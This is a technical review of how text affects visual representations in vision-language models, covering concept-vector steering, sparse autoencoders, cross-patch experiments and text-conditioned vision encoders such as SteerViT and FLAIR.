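In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026), the researchers took image tokens from earlier layers of the same two models and inserted them at a later layer. The captions kept nearly the same meaning, even across large gaps in depth. This suggests that the mismatch is mild and that late updates to image tokens rarely change what these models write. However, the text tokens may already contain the visual information by then, and a score for overall meaning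 may not reflect a single wrong colour. Ghosh and colleagues also removed the image tokens after a chosen layer, which harmed captions more than single-token answers. An answer such as "red" may therefore depend less on late changes to the image tokens than a full description does.

A better control would always put the question after the image and vary only the text before the image. Suppose freezing lowers the gap by 1.5 when that text is the question, and by 1.2 when it is a neutral text of the same length. Only the difference of 0.3 would then be evidence for an effect of the earlier question.

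### Adding or removing an attribute

In addition to the freezing experiment, Song and colleagues intervened on the concept vectors (Appendix H). They added the vector for the relevant object's colour or shape to the tokens of either object, at strengths from −120 to 120. The logit gap rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. The range of effects was much wider at the relevant object than at the other one, especially in late layers. They conclude that the text strengthens the attributes in the relevant object's tokens, and that this is also where the change affects the answer.

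The intervention shows that late layers can use colour and shape information at this position, but the result would look the same if the text never changed that information. Suppose the last token reads the heart with a weight of 0.9 and the triangle with a weight of 0.1. Adding 10 units of red would then raise the score of "red" by 9 at the heart and by 1 at the triangle, a difference that comes entirely from the readout.

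A more specific test would undo only the change the text caused. If the heart's projection onto red is 7 when the question is about the heart and 6 when it is about the triangle, a researcher could subtract 1 × V_red from the heart's state in the first run. A smaller logit gap would show that the model's confidence depends on the larger projection onto red. Counting how many answers change would show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

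### Isolating the text's effect on image tokens

The text-swap cross-patch would test the text's full effect on the image tokens, at its normal size and without blocking other updates. In the left/right task, it would show whether image tokens from a run that asks about the object on the right are enough to make the model name that object when the question is about the one on the left.

Song and colleagues did not run a cross-patch, and two related experiments do not settle whether answers depend on text-induced changes in image tokens. Gupta and Gandelsman patched between question-first and image-first prompts, but they replaced only the last token's state. Abhinandan and colleagues used knockouts, which do not show what information the image tokens contain.

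The closest experiments come from robotics. π0.5 is a robot-control model that outputs arm movements instead of words. It is built on PaliGemma, so its image tokens can attend to the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues replaced this model's image tokens with those from a run with a different instruction, which could redirect the arm to that instruction's object. Swann and colleagues also found the target's location in later text and readout tokens, so the image tokens are not the only ones that carry it.

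The *Seeing Is Not Reaching* team also used attention knockouts in the same model, after moving the requested object away from its usual place in training:

- With no knockout, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials.
- When image tokens could not attend to the instruction, it did so in none.
- When the tokens that generate the movement could not attend to the instruction directly, it did so in 64.

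The instruction's effect on the image tokens thus helped the arm find the object, while its direct effect tended to send the arm to the object's old place. Blocking attention from image tokens to the instruction is more specific than freezing the image tokens, because they can still update and exchange information with each other. But blocking could still disrupt the model in other ways, and a result for arm movements in a model with full attention may not apply to verbal answers in Qwen2.5-VL. The same test would be simple to run on Qwen2.5-VL, with the question repeated after the image so that the model can still read it.

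### Where in the model the change occurs

Because the vision encoders of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 receive only pixels, these effects are image-token recoding inside the decoder, not an encoder change.

Song and colleagues' probes were near chance in the early decoder layers and did best in the middle to late ones, although their conclusion says the relevance signal appears in "early to mid layers". The early image-token states may still differ between texts, but not in a way that lets the probes reliably identify the relevant object. The stronger colour and shape signals in the spatial task appear later still, so the study supports recoding in the decoder's middle and late layers, not its early ones.

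## What does adding a concept feature by hand show?

Song and colleagues changed a model's answers by adding relevance vectors to its image tokens. Other researchers have steered models with vectors for concepts such as "red" or "pencil". These experiments show what a model does when a feature is present at some place in the network, but not whether text ever puts it there.

### Where concept vectors come from

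The simplest method is a difference of means, which Song and colleagues applied to pictures to make their colour and shape vectors. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text alone. For each of four kinds of visual concept (attributes, objects, counting and spatial relations), Gan, Fu and colleagues collected 20 sentences, each with one word that expresses the concept, such as "red" in "The red car stopped at the light". They ran the sentences through a language model, averaged the states at the concept words and subtracted the average state at the other words. Their attribute vector averages over "red", "beautiful" and other attribute words, so it represents attributes in general rather than redness.

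A second kind of vector comes from a probe, a linear classifier that computes w · h + b from a state h. Its weights w point in the direction that best separates tokens with the concept from tokens without it, which can differ from the difference of means. Suppose the two groups differ on average by 3 along a very noisy direction and by 1 along a direction with almost no noise. The difference of means points mostly along the first direction, but w points mostly along the second. Adding the probe's vector may therefore leave out most of what normally changes when the concept is present.

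The third source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

f_i(h) = σ(w_i · h + b_i), ĥ = b + Σ_i f_i(h) d_i.

Here f_i(h) is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, σ is a function that sets weak activations to zero, and ĥ is the reconstructed state. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. The state of a red heart might equal 4 times a "red" direction plus 3 times a "heart" direction, plus some error. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Gan and colleagues used published SAEs for the text-only Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. In each layer, fewer than 10 of the 16,000 or more features matched any one of their four kinds of concept.

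A researcher can steer with an SAE by adding a multiple of d_i to the state, or by setting f_i to a chosen value and using the reconstruction ĥ in place of h. The second method also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. Adding h − ĥ back removes this side effect.

### One vector in four places

Suppose a researcher gives a model a picture of a blue heart, followed by the question "What colour is the heart?" The researcher adds a vector for "red" somewhere in the model, and the answer changes from "blue" to "red". What this shows depends on where the researcher added the vector.

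| Where "red" is added | What the changed answer shows | What could produce the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| A layer of the vision encoder | The later stages can turn this encoder feature into the word "red" | The feature stands for something that usually goes with red, such as ripe fruit |
| Image tokens in the decoder | Later decoder layers can use redness stored at image positions | Later tokens copy the idea of red from there without linking it to the heart |
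| Question tokens | Later tokens can use redness stored in the question | The vector acts as if the question had mentioned red |
| The last token | The remaining layers can turn the vector into the word "red" | The vector raises the score of "red" whatever the picture shows |

Adding a concept vector at the last token is the least informative test of vision, because the vector may work just as well without an image. The result of adding it at the question tokens depends on the attention mask. In PaliGemma, image tokens can attend to question tokens, so the vector can also affect the image tokens.

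Adding the vector only to the heart's image tokens is a more specific test. If the model then calls the heart red but still calls the triangle green, it has linked the colour to the right object. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They could change "a running dog" to "a running cat" in the model's description, while largely preserving the rest, by adding and subtracting text-SAE directions at selected image tokens. They report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them over the best method that steers only visual features.

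These local edits work only if the vectors at an object's position describe that object. Kravets and colleagues tested this with a small Gemma model as the decoder, checking whether the image token with the strongest response for an object lay inside that object's box. It did in 92.7% of cases with the DINOv2 encoder but only 20.1% with CLIP. They had also trained the connector to produce image tokens that a text SAE can reconstruct, so their success doesn't show that ordinary image tokens respond equally well to text vectors.

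### Vectors from text alone

Gan and colleagues first tested colour by showing PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and adding a "red" direction from a text SAE to all image tokens at layer 20. At first the model favoured yellow-orange. As they increased the strength, "orange" became most likely at around 50, and "red" above 75. With other images, the most likely colour shifted from green through teal to blue, and from purple through pink to red.

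They conclude that textual features can integrate with and modify visual understanding. The intermediate colours suggest that the vector mixes with what is in the picture, but a change in word scores alone could also produce them. Suppose the scores start at 10 for "yellow", 8 for "orange" and 2 for "red", and each unit of the vector's strength adds nothing to "yellow", 0.14 to "red", and 0.06 to "orange" because "orange" is related to "red". "Orange" then leads at strengths between about 33 and 75, and "red" leads above that, without any mixing. Adding the same vector to a grey image would help separate the two explanations. If "orange" rises there too, the rise doesn't depend on the yellow in the picture.

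Their main experiment used PaliGemma2 with 3 and 10 billion parameters and Idefics3 with 8 billion. The vectors came from the text-only models on which all three are built. The questions came from the CV-Bench benchmark and covered spatial relations and counting. For each vector, the researchers tried 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions, then tested the best combination on 150 others. They never steered the output token. The table gives the accuracy with difference-of-means vectors.

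| Model and task | No vector | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, relations | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B, relations | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B, relations | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% |

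For relations, most of the gain came from steering the text tokens, which added 6 to 11 correct answers out of 150. Steering the image tokens added 4 and 5 in two models and lost 1 in the third. For counting, steering the image tokens worked slightly better, but by no more than three questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Comparing these steering positions only partly separates recoding from readout. Idefics3 has a causal mask, so steering the text after the image leaves the image tokens unchanged, and the 6.7-point gain for relations must come from the readout. In PaliGemma2, the image tokens can attend to the steered text in every later layer, so its larger gain of 7.3 points could involve both. Steering the text while holding the image tokens at their unsteered values would separate the two. The results from steering the image tokens show only that adding a vector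 there can help a little.

The gains were much larger on some datasets for which the researchers had not tuned the layer or strength. On CLEVR, a set of drawn scenes with simple solids, Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Here the researchers used a small validation set to choose whether to add the vector to text tokens, image tokens or both. They don't report which they chose for each model, so the largest gains don't show where the vector had its effect.

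It is also doubtful that the vector made Idefics3 see the CLEVR scenes better. Without steering, the model scored higher on Super-CLEVR (66.5%) than on CLEVR, even though Gan and colleagues consider Super-CLEVR harder. Something other than the difficulty of counting may have lowered its CLEVR score, such as how it interpreted the question or gave its answer. Comparing its wrong answers before and after steering would help test this.

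Vectors for the wrong concept sometimes helped. The attribute vector, for example, improved answers about spatial relations, and Gan and colleagues suggest that it helps the model identify the objects in question. A vector could also help for a reason unrelated to its concept, especially after a search over 96 combinations of layer and strength. Running the same search with random vectors would show how often this happens, but the study reports no results for random vectors.

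Written instructions helped much less than the vectors did, at least with the prompts tested. The researchers chose the best of 30 prompts for each task, such as one that asks the model to focus on relative positions. On CV-Bench, these prompts changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +2.0 points.

### Features inside the vision encoder

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, moved the intervention to the output of the vision encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors after layer 22 of CLIP and inserted it between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then set one feature to a fixed value at every image position and did not change the language model.

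In one example, the researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they strengthened a feature for pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became only about pencils. They could also suppress objects by making a feature increasingly negative. When they did this with a "knife" feature, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the strawberries next to them.

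In a broader test, LLaVA said in one word what an image showed, and CLIP compared this word with the 16 pictures that most strongly activate the steered feature. Matching words and pictures score 0.283 on average, and random pairs score 0.185.

| Image shown to LLaVA | Features tested | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
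| 1,000 photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Steering therefore moved the answers from about a quarter of the way between random and matching pairs to more than three quarters. The result for 1,000 features is stronger evidence than the poem, because the researchers did not pick those features for their effects. But inserting the SAE loses information. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's last layer with the same limit of 20 active features, and these captured only 66.8% of the variation in that layer's vectors.

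In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) added features halfway through the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, again with a white image. They asked each model what it saw and used the answer as a name for the feature. Random vectors of the same length and randomly chosen features both produced much worse names, so the models' answers depended on which direction the researchers added.

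The researchers also tested whether these names match what activates the features in normal use. They used an image generator to make pictures from each name, then checked whether the feature responded more strongly to these than to random photographs. The AUC was 0.675 for Gemma 3 and 0.655 for InternVL3, where 0.5 is chance. Names based on the photographs that most activate a feature reached 0.791 and 0.775. The effect of adding a feature is therefore only a rough guide to what normally activates it, though some of the gap may come from poorly worded names or poor generated pictures.

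In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 to 15% of CLIP's neurons and SAE features were steerable, meaning that changing them had a clear effect. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to produce sparse features, so it needs no separate SAE, and connects the result to a Llama model. Suppressing the features for an object's true label and boosting those for a random label changed the model's description of the image. The effect grew in proportion to the strength of the boost and the number of features boosted.

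Adding a concept feature by hand shows that the later stages of the model use such features. But all of the image encoders in these experiments receive only pixels, so a prompt does not change the features they produce.

Developers can add a mechanism that lets text change a model's visual features. *NeuronEye* (2026) groups SAE features into concepts, selects the groups relevant to the question and activates them in particular image patches. But its success isn't evidence that text changes visual features in models without this mechanism.

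### When do images and words share features?

A text vector can affect image tokens the way it affects words only if the decoder uses similar directions for both. Studies disagree about when this similarity begins.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a single learned matrix. Because the language model never changed, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on its text activations still fitted it. The researchers applied these SAEs to the image tokens at each layer and measured how well the SAE reconstructed the tokens, how many features it needed, and whether any of the three most active features had a description that matched the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image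 tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked the other way, from words to pictures. They took the state of a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average state of 100 other words. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the states of the image tokens at that layer pointed in a similar direction to the resulting vector. They then asked a different model, GPT-5, what the picture showed.

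At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the pictures for animals, about 70% for seasons and about 50% for activities when the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Pictures for famous people and nationalities failed at every layer. Some of the successful pictures contained the written word instead of the object, so the shared feature may sometimes link a word to its spelling in an image.

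Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose the first number in an image token's state is specific to images, and the second is the direction for the word "red". A red picture gives (12, 1) and a green one gives (12, −1). A text SAE reconstructs both badly because it wasn't trained on states with such a large first number. But if a researcher subtracts the average image state, (12, 0), the red picture's state becomes (0, 1), which points along the "red" direction, and the green one's becomes (0, −1), which points the opposite way. Wybitul and colleagues did this kind of subtraction, using a grey image as the baseline, while Venhoff and colleagues analysed the whole state.

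An optimised picture also shows only that some image can match a word's direction, not that ordinary photographs do. Wybitul and colleagues have some encouraging evidence on photographs, but for only two concepts. In the early and late layers, the vector for "apple" was closer to 100 photographs of apples than to 100 of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange".

The models also differ, since Venhoff and colleagues kept the language model frozen, whereas Gemma 3's language model learned to process images and could have adapted to them. Even among frozen language models, Kravets and colleagues found the late convergence in Gemma 2 but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the image tokens never came to resemble text features without special training. In Gemma 3, the optimised pictures became almost unrecognisable at layers 15 and 20, but pictures of animals made with InternVL3-8B showed no such drop.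 Wybitul and colleagues point out that an unrecognisable picture may mean only that the optimisation failed, so their method can demonstrate a shared direction but not rule one out.

The layer where an added vector works best doesn't show whether the vector changes what the model represents in the image or only how it reads the image out. Gan and colleagues found that layer 5 worked best for spatial relations in PaliGemma2-3B, which is built on the same Gemma 2 model in which Venhoff and colleagues found convergence at layer 18. But a vector added at layer 5 stays in the residual stream, so later layers may be the ones that use it.

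### From a forced effect to a natural one

If adding "red" to the image tokens by hand makes the model say "red", then that feature in those tokens can influence the answer. This doesn't show that text changes answers the same way. For that, the text would also have to change the feature in those tokens, and by enough to affect the answer. In a causal decoder that receives the image first, adding "red" by hand can change the answer even though no question can add it, because image tokens can't attend to text that comes after them.

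The way to repair the argument is to begin with the natural change. For a vector v of length 1, compute

δ = average over pictures of v · [h(x, q₂) − h(x, q₁)],

where h(x, q) is the state of the heart's image tokens when text q stands before picture x. If replacing "shape" with "color" in the instruction raises the average amount of "red" from 6.0 to 6.4, δ is 0.4. An intervention of strength 50 is then 125 times as large as the effect it is supposed to explain.

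An intervention's size can also be compared with the difference between pictures. If red hearts average 6 and blue hearts −2, adding 8 makes a blue heart's tokens about as red as those of a real red heart. Interventions up to this size can test how the decoder uses redness from an image, but only those up to δ test what the text does with it. Scaling down the result of a larger intervention isn't safe, because the effect may appear only above some threshold.

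Very strong vectors can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to vision. *Revis* (2026) studies vectors meant to stop models from naming absent objects, and finds that they mix visual information with expectations learned from language. At extreme strengths, the model's output broke down, and it tended to write placeholders such as "image.jpg". *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) examines two methods with the same aim. One changed how likely the model was to end the caption rather than continue it, and the other changed how often the model used certain words. A caption that ends sooner has fewer chances to mention an absent object, even if the model represents the image as before.

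A researcher can apply the natural change without letting it build up over the layers by copying only the amount of "red" from the run on q₂ at each image token and layer. Li and colleagues did much the same at the last token with their direction for choosing between image and knowledge. Copying only "red" is the cross-patch limited to one direction, so comparing it with the full cross-patch shows how much of the recoded image tokens' effect depends on "red".

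Random vectors of equal length are a necessary but weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only about 10/√4,096 ≈ 0.16 along any given direction, so it mostly misses the directions the decoder uses. A "green" vector of the same length is a harder test, because it should raise "green" and not "red". Adding vectors for unrelated concepts can test whether any meaningful direction would have the same effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' vector for visible against expected colours needs such controls too. A researcher who searches for the best layer and strength for "red" should do the same for the control vectors.

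Adding the feature to the run on q₁ shows whether it is enough to change the answer, but the experiment should also remove it from the run on q₂ to show whether the answer needs it. As with Song and colleagues' colour vectors, it should remove only what the text added, here 0.4. Negative SAE values, like those Pach and colleagues used for knives, remove more than this, because an SAE feature is normally zero when its concept is absent.

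| Natural change under text | Adding it to the run on q₁ | Removing it from the run on q₂ | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing to add | Nothing to remove | Text doesn't act through this feature here, even if a large vector changes the answer |
| Present | Answer moves towards q₂'s | Answer moves back | Text acts partly through this feature |
| Present | Answer moves towards q₂'s | No effect | The feature can move the answer, but other effects of the text make it unnecessary |
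| Present | No effect | Answer moves back | The feature matters only together with another effect of the text, such as a changed readout |
| Present | No effect | No effect | Text changes the feature, but the answer doesn't depend on the change |

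## What happens when text is built into the vision encoder?

The effects of text described so far all arise after the vision encoder. A few models feed text into the encoder itself, so the same image can produce different encoder activations under two prompts. These models show how text can change those activations and what a model gains from the change. They are not evidence about LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, whose encoders receive only pixels.

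### Scaling feature maps with a question

The idea is older than today's vision-language models. To answer questions about photographs, de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, let the question adjust a ResNet. A ResNet is a convolutional network that represents a picture as a stack of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature occurs at each position. Most of its layers include batch normalisation, which rescales each map c:

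BN(F_c) = γ_c (F_c − μ_c) / √(σ_c² + ε) + β_c.

Here F_c is the map's value at some position, μ_c and σ_c² are its mean and variance, and ε is a small constant. The scale γ_c and the offset β_c are learned numbers, normally the same for every input. In conditional batch normalisation, a small network predicts a change to both from a vector e_q that represents the question:

γ̂_c = γ_c + Δγ_c(e_q), β̂_c = β_c + Δβ_c(e_q).

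The researchers froze all the ResNet's own weights, including γ and β, so the question could change the feature maps only through the two added terms.

Suppose a map for redness has a scale γ = 1 and a shift β = 0, and its normalised value is 1 at a red heart and −1 at a green triangle. A question about colour might add 0.5 to γ, which changes those values to 1.5 and −1.5. A question about shape might subtract 1 from γ, which sets the map to zero everywhere. The adjustment is the same at every position, so one layer can strengthen redness throughout the picture but can't single out the heart. Later layers, which combine many maps, may turn the uniform adjustment into a local one.

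Making the scales and offsets depend on the question raised accuracy on VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, from 58.05% to 60.82%. Retraining them without that dependence reached only 58.98%. The original model already used the question to decide which parts of the final feature maps to attend to, so the gain came on top of a text-dependent readout.

De Vries and colleagues were motivated partly by research on people. They cite a 2015 study by Boutonnet and Lupyan in which hearing particular words altered the P1, an early brain response related to low-level visual features. Researchers still dispute whether words change perception itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language modulates vision* that even where experiments find an effect of words, it may arise in cognitive processes other than perception.

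If words matter from the first steps of vision, giving the question to the ResNet's earliest stages should help. The researchers tested this on VQA and on GuessWhat?!, in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about one object in a picture. They gave the question to the last of the ResNet's four stages, then to the last two, and so on. The table also shows the change from each row to the next.

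| Stages that receive the question | VQA accuracy | Change | GuessWhat?! error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.12% | | 29.92% | |
| Last | 57.68% | +1.56 | 26.42% | −3.50 |
| Last two | 58.29% | +0.61 | 25.24% | −1.18 |
| Last three | 58.32% | +0.03 | 25.31% | +0.07 |
| All four | 58.56% | +0.24 | 25.06% | −0.25 |

The two earliest stages account for 0.27 of the 2.44 points gained on VQA (11%) and 0.18 of the 4.86 points gained on GuessWhat?! (4%). De Vries and colleagues conclude that modulating the early stages is beneficial, but differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The experiment also modulates the early stages only when the later ones already receive the question, so it shows that early modulation adds little to late modulation but doesn't test early modulation by itself.

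The researchers also plotted the features that the ResNet produced for 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions. With conditional batch normalisation, the features formed separate groups for yes/no answers, numbers and other answers. Without it, they did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the question organised the visual features usefully. But the wording of a question such as "How many…?" usually reveals the type of answer, so the groups could form even if the features contained nothing new about the picture.

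Results on GuessWhat?! give better evidence that the visual features improved. When the model already knew the object's category and location, adding ordinary visual features of the object raised its error from 21.5% to 22.55%, while adding features adjusted by the question lowered it to 19.52%.

Early access to text may matter more for some words than for others. In *Modulating Bottom-Up and Top-Down Visual Processing via Language-Conditional Filters*, Kesen, Can and colleagues (2020) studied a network that outlines the object described in a text. The first half of the network condenses the picture into smaller and smaller maps, and the second half expands them back to full size. They let the text control filters in one half or in both, and scored the network on how well its predicted outline overlapped with the true one.

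| Where text controls the filters | Descriptions with a colour word | Descriptions without one |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 60.40 | 60.02 |
| Second half | 52.59 | 59.59 |
| Both halves | 62.98 | 63.57 |

Text in the first half has an advantage because more layers can process its effects, but that alone would not explain why the advantage is nearly 8 points with colour words and less than half a point without them. The condensed maps probably lose some colour unless the text marks it as important early enough. However, the network's input comes from an ordinary pretrained network that doesn't receive the text, so even the first half works on features that are already well removed from the pixels.

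### Patches that attend to the text

SteerViT, the text-conditioned encoder by Ruthardt and colleagues, can change each patch differently. It starts from a frozen vision transformer, usually DINOv2, which learned from images without text. A separate frozen language model turns the prompt into text vectors H. Before every other one of the encoder's 12 layers, a new cross-attention layer lets the patch vectors Z attend to these text vectors:

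Z ← Z + tanh(α) · softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, with Q = Z W_Q, K = H W_K and V = H W_V.

Each of the six new layers learns its own gate, a number α that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the model at first behaves exactly like the original encoder, and text gains influence only as training moves α away from 0.

Suppose a gate has reached α = 0.5, so tanh(α) ≈ 0.46. Suppose also that the patch at the heart holds colour and shape as (1, 1). If the cross-attention returns (1, 0) for a prompt about colour and (0, 1) for one about shape, the patch becomes (1.46, 1) or (1, 1.46). The frozen layers that follow process different vectors for the two prompts.

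The training task makes the text indispensable. The model gets a picture and a description of one object, and a linear classifier predicts from each patch vector whether the patch belongs to that object. If y_i is the fraction of patch i's pixels that lie on the object and p_i is the model's prediction, the loss is

L = −Σ y_i log p_i.

The correct answer for an image changes with each description, so the model can't solve the task from pixels alone. Training used 2.28 million image-text pairs from 162,000 images and adjusted 21 million new parameters.

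The text also affects parts of the encoder that training left unchanged. Ruthardt and colleagues joined four photographs into one picture and looked at the CLS token, an extra token that summarises the whole picture. They measured how well its attention in the encoder's last layer matched the outline of a named object. The score rose from 14.3% with DINOv2 to 50.2% with SteerViT. Both models have the same weights in this attention layer, so the attention must have moved because the text changed the vectors entering the layer.

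### Early against late fusion

To find out whether text has to enter inside the encoder, the researchers trained a late version, in which the patches attend to the text only after DINOv2's last layer. In this version, all of DINOv2's own activations are the same for every prompt, as with the query-aware connectors described earlier. They compared the two versions on three tests:

- **Conditional retrieval.** The researchers digitally added one of five objects, such as a fruit bowl, to photographs of the same kind of scene, such as kitchens. Given one picture with a fruit bowl and a prompt that names it, the model has to find another picture with a fruit bowl among 495. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
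- **Personal-object discrimination.** The model has to tell one particular mug from other mugs, with a detailed description as the prompt.
- **Fine-grained classification.** A linear probe has to tell apart similar classes, such as breeds of dog, when the prompt gives only the general category, "dog".

| | Conditional retrieval | Personal objects | Fine-grained classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without text | 43.7 | 29.6 | 89.0 |
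| Text after the last layer | 93.3 | 36.6 | 91.8 |
| Text inside the encoder | 96.0 | 58.1 | 87.7 |

In retrieval, the late version achieved 95% of the early version's gain, so DINOv2's finished patch vectors must already contain enough information about most of the added objects for the text to pick them out afterwards. For personal objects, the late version achieved only a quarter of the early version's gain, but the gap between them depended on how detailed the prompt was. With a prompt such as "mug", the late version scored 26.5 and the early version 27.9, both slightly below DINOv2 without text.

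In classification, the late version did better, and text inside the encoder lowered the score below that of plain DINOv2. The prompt "dog" doesn't help distinguish breeds, and changing the encoder's activations in response to it may obscure details that do.

The results for personal objects have at least two possible explanations. DINOv2 may discard details such as the print on a mug before its last layer, unless the text preserves them. Or the details may survive, but matching them to a long description may take several layers. If the late version also has fewer than the early version's six cross-attention layers, that difference could account for part of the gap. An experiment like de Vries and colleagues' could help distinguish these explanations, with the text entering only the last two layers, then the last four, and so on.

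How much early fusion improves retrieval also depends on the encoder. SigLIP learned from captioned images, and MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Encoder | Without text | Text after the last layer | Text inside the encoder | Advantage of early fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.7 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 2.7 |
| SigLIP | 38.3 | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 |
| MAE | 21.8 | 41.0 | 74.9 | 33.9 |

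Late fusion can only use what the encoder's last layer provides, and MAE's last layer apparently provides little that helps identify an object. Text inside the encoder, by contrast, can influence the features while the encoder is computing them.

### How the change develops from layer to layer

Ruthardt and colleagues also measured how far the text moved the encoder's representation of the whole picture after each layer. They used the cosine distance, 1 − cos(z, z′), between SteerViT's representation z and the representation z′ from the original encoder without text. In the version built on DINOv2, the representation stayed close to the original until the final layers, then moved away sharply. In the SigLIP version, it moved away gradually. In the MAE version, it moved far away in the middle layers but came back towards the original in the last ones.

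The DINOv2 result is consistent with the small advantage of early fusion in retrieval. Text could enter from the first layers onward, but most of the change appears near the end, where the late-fusion version also adds text. A trained model may therefore make little use of text in its early layers, even when the text is available there.

The MAE result shows that comparing only an encoder's final output can be misleading. The modified MAE encoder's last layers are relatively close to the original's, yet retrieval improved from 21.8% to 74.9%, so the remaining differences must have been useful.

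Because the original encoder receives no text, part of the measured change may be the same for every prompt. Comparing the same picture under the prompts "fruit bowl" and "kitchen towel" would isolate the part that depends on the wording.

Scaling the gates also varies how strongly the text affects the features, without retraining. Ruthardt and colleagues multiplied every α by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 restores the original encoder exactly. For DINOv2 and SigLIP, a factor of 0.6 gave the best compromise. The features still followed the prompt well, and their average score on classification and segmentation was slightly higher than the original encoder's. Unlike the hand-made concept vectors of the previous section, this intervention stays within the range of changes that the text itself produces.

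### Text-sensitive output does not reveal where text acted

With the right prompt, the late version of SteerViT scores 93.3% in retrieval without changing any of DINOv2's activations. A high retrieval score alone therefore doesn't show that text changed how the encoder represents the image.

FLAIR is another model whose output depends on text while its patch vectors do not. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, first compute all patch vectors V from the pixels alone. A vector t for the caption then determines how to average them:

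v = softmax(t W_Q (V W_K)ᵀ / √d) V W_V.

Suppose an image has two patches, a heart with the vector (1, 0) and a triangle with the vector (0, 1), and we ignore the value matrix W_V. A caption about the heart might give the patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so their weighted average is (0.9, 0.1). A caption about the triangle might reverse the weights, which gives (0.1, 0.9). Xiao and colleagues call the result a text-conditioned image representation. By the definitions used here, it is a readout change, because the text changes only the weights and the patch vectors stay the same.

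Ruthardt and colleagues tested several designs on conditional retrieval, both with the right prompt and with one that names a different object. The table shows averages over the six kinds of scene.

| Model | Where text first meets the image | Right object named | Wrong object named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Added to the finished image vector | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | In the language model | 76.0% | 52.3% |
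| FLAIR | When averaging finished patch vectors | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| SteerViT | Inside the encoder | 96.0% | 47.7% |

With CLIP, Ruthardt and colleagues added the prompt's vector to every image's vector. This moves all the images in the same direction, so it hardly affects which are most alike. They also call this late fusion, but it has little in common with the trained late-fusion version of SteerViT, which can treat each image differently.

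The wrong prompt lowered SteerViT's accuracy by about 48 points, which shows that its high score depends on the content of the text and not just on the extra training. But FLAIR also lost 29 points and InternVL3-2B lost 24, even though neither model's vision encoder receives text. (Only the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, which lost 7.6 points, fits Ruthardt and colleagues' description of such language models as mildly sensitive to the wrong prompt.) A wrong-text control can therefore show that text matters, but locating its effect still requires the stage-by-stage comparison of activations described earlier.

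Text-sensitive features may also contain the text rather than anything about the picture. Xiao and colleagues had to guard against this when they trained FLAIR to tell matching from mismatched pictures and captions. If the model uses one caption to determine the average and then compares the result with a different caption, it can detect the mismatch by comparing the two captions and ignoring the picture. They therefore always used the same caption for both steps, so the model had to use the picture to detect a mismatch.

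### What the encoder gains from the actual question

Text-guided encoders can also serve as the first stage of a full vision-language model. *TG-LLaVA* uses learned vectors to carry the instruction into LLaVA's vision encoder. Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, instead let the image patches attend to the words of the question in every encoder layer. They froze the language model and trained only the encoder and the connector. For comparison, they gave an ordinary encoder the same further training on the same data.

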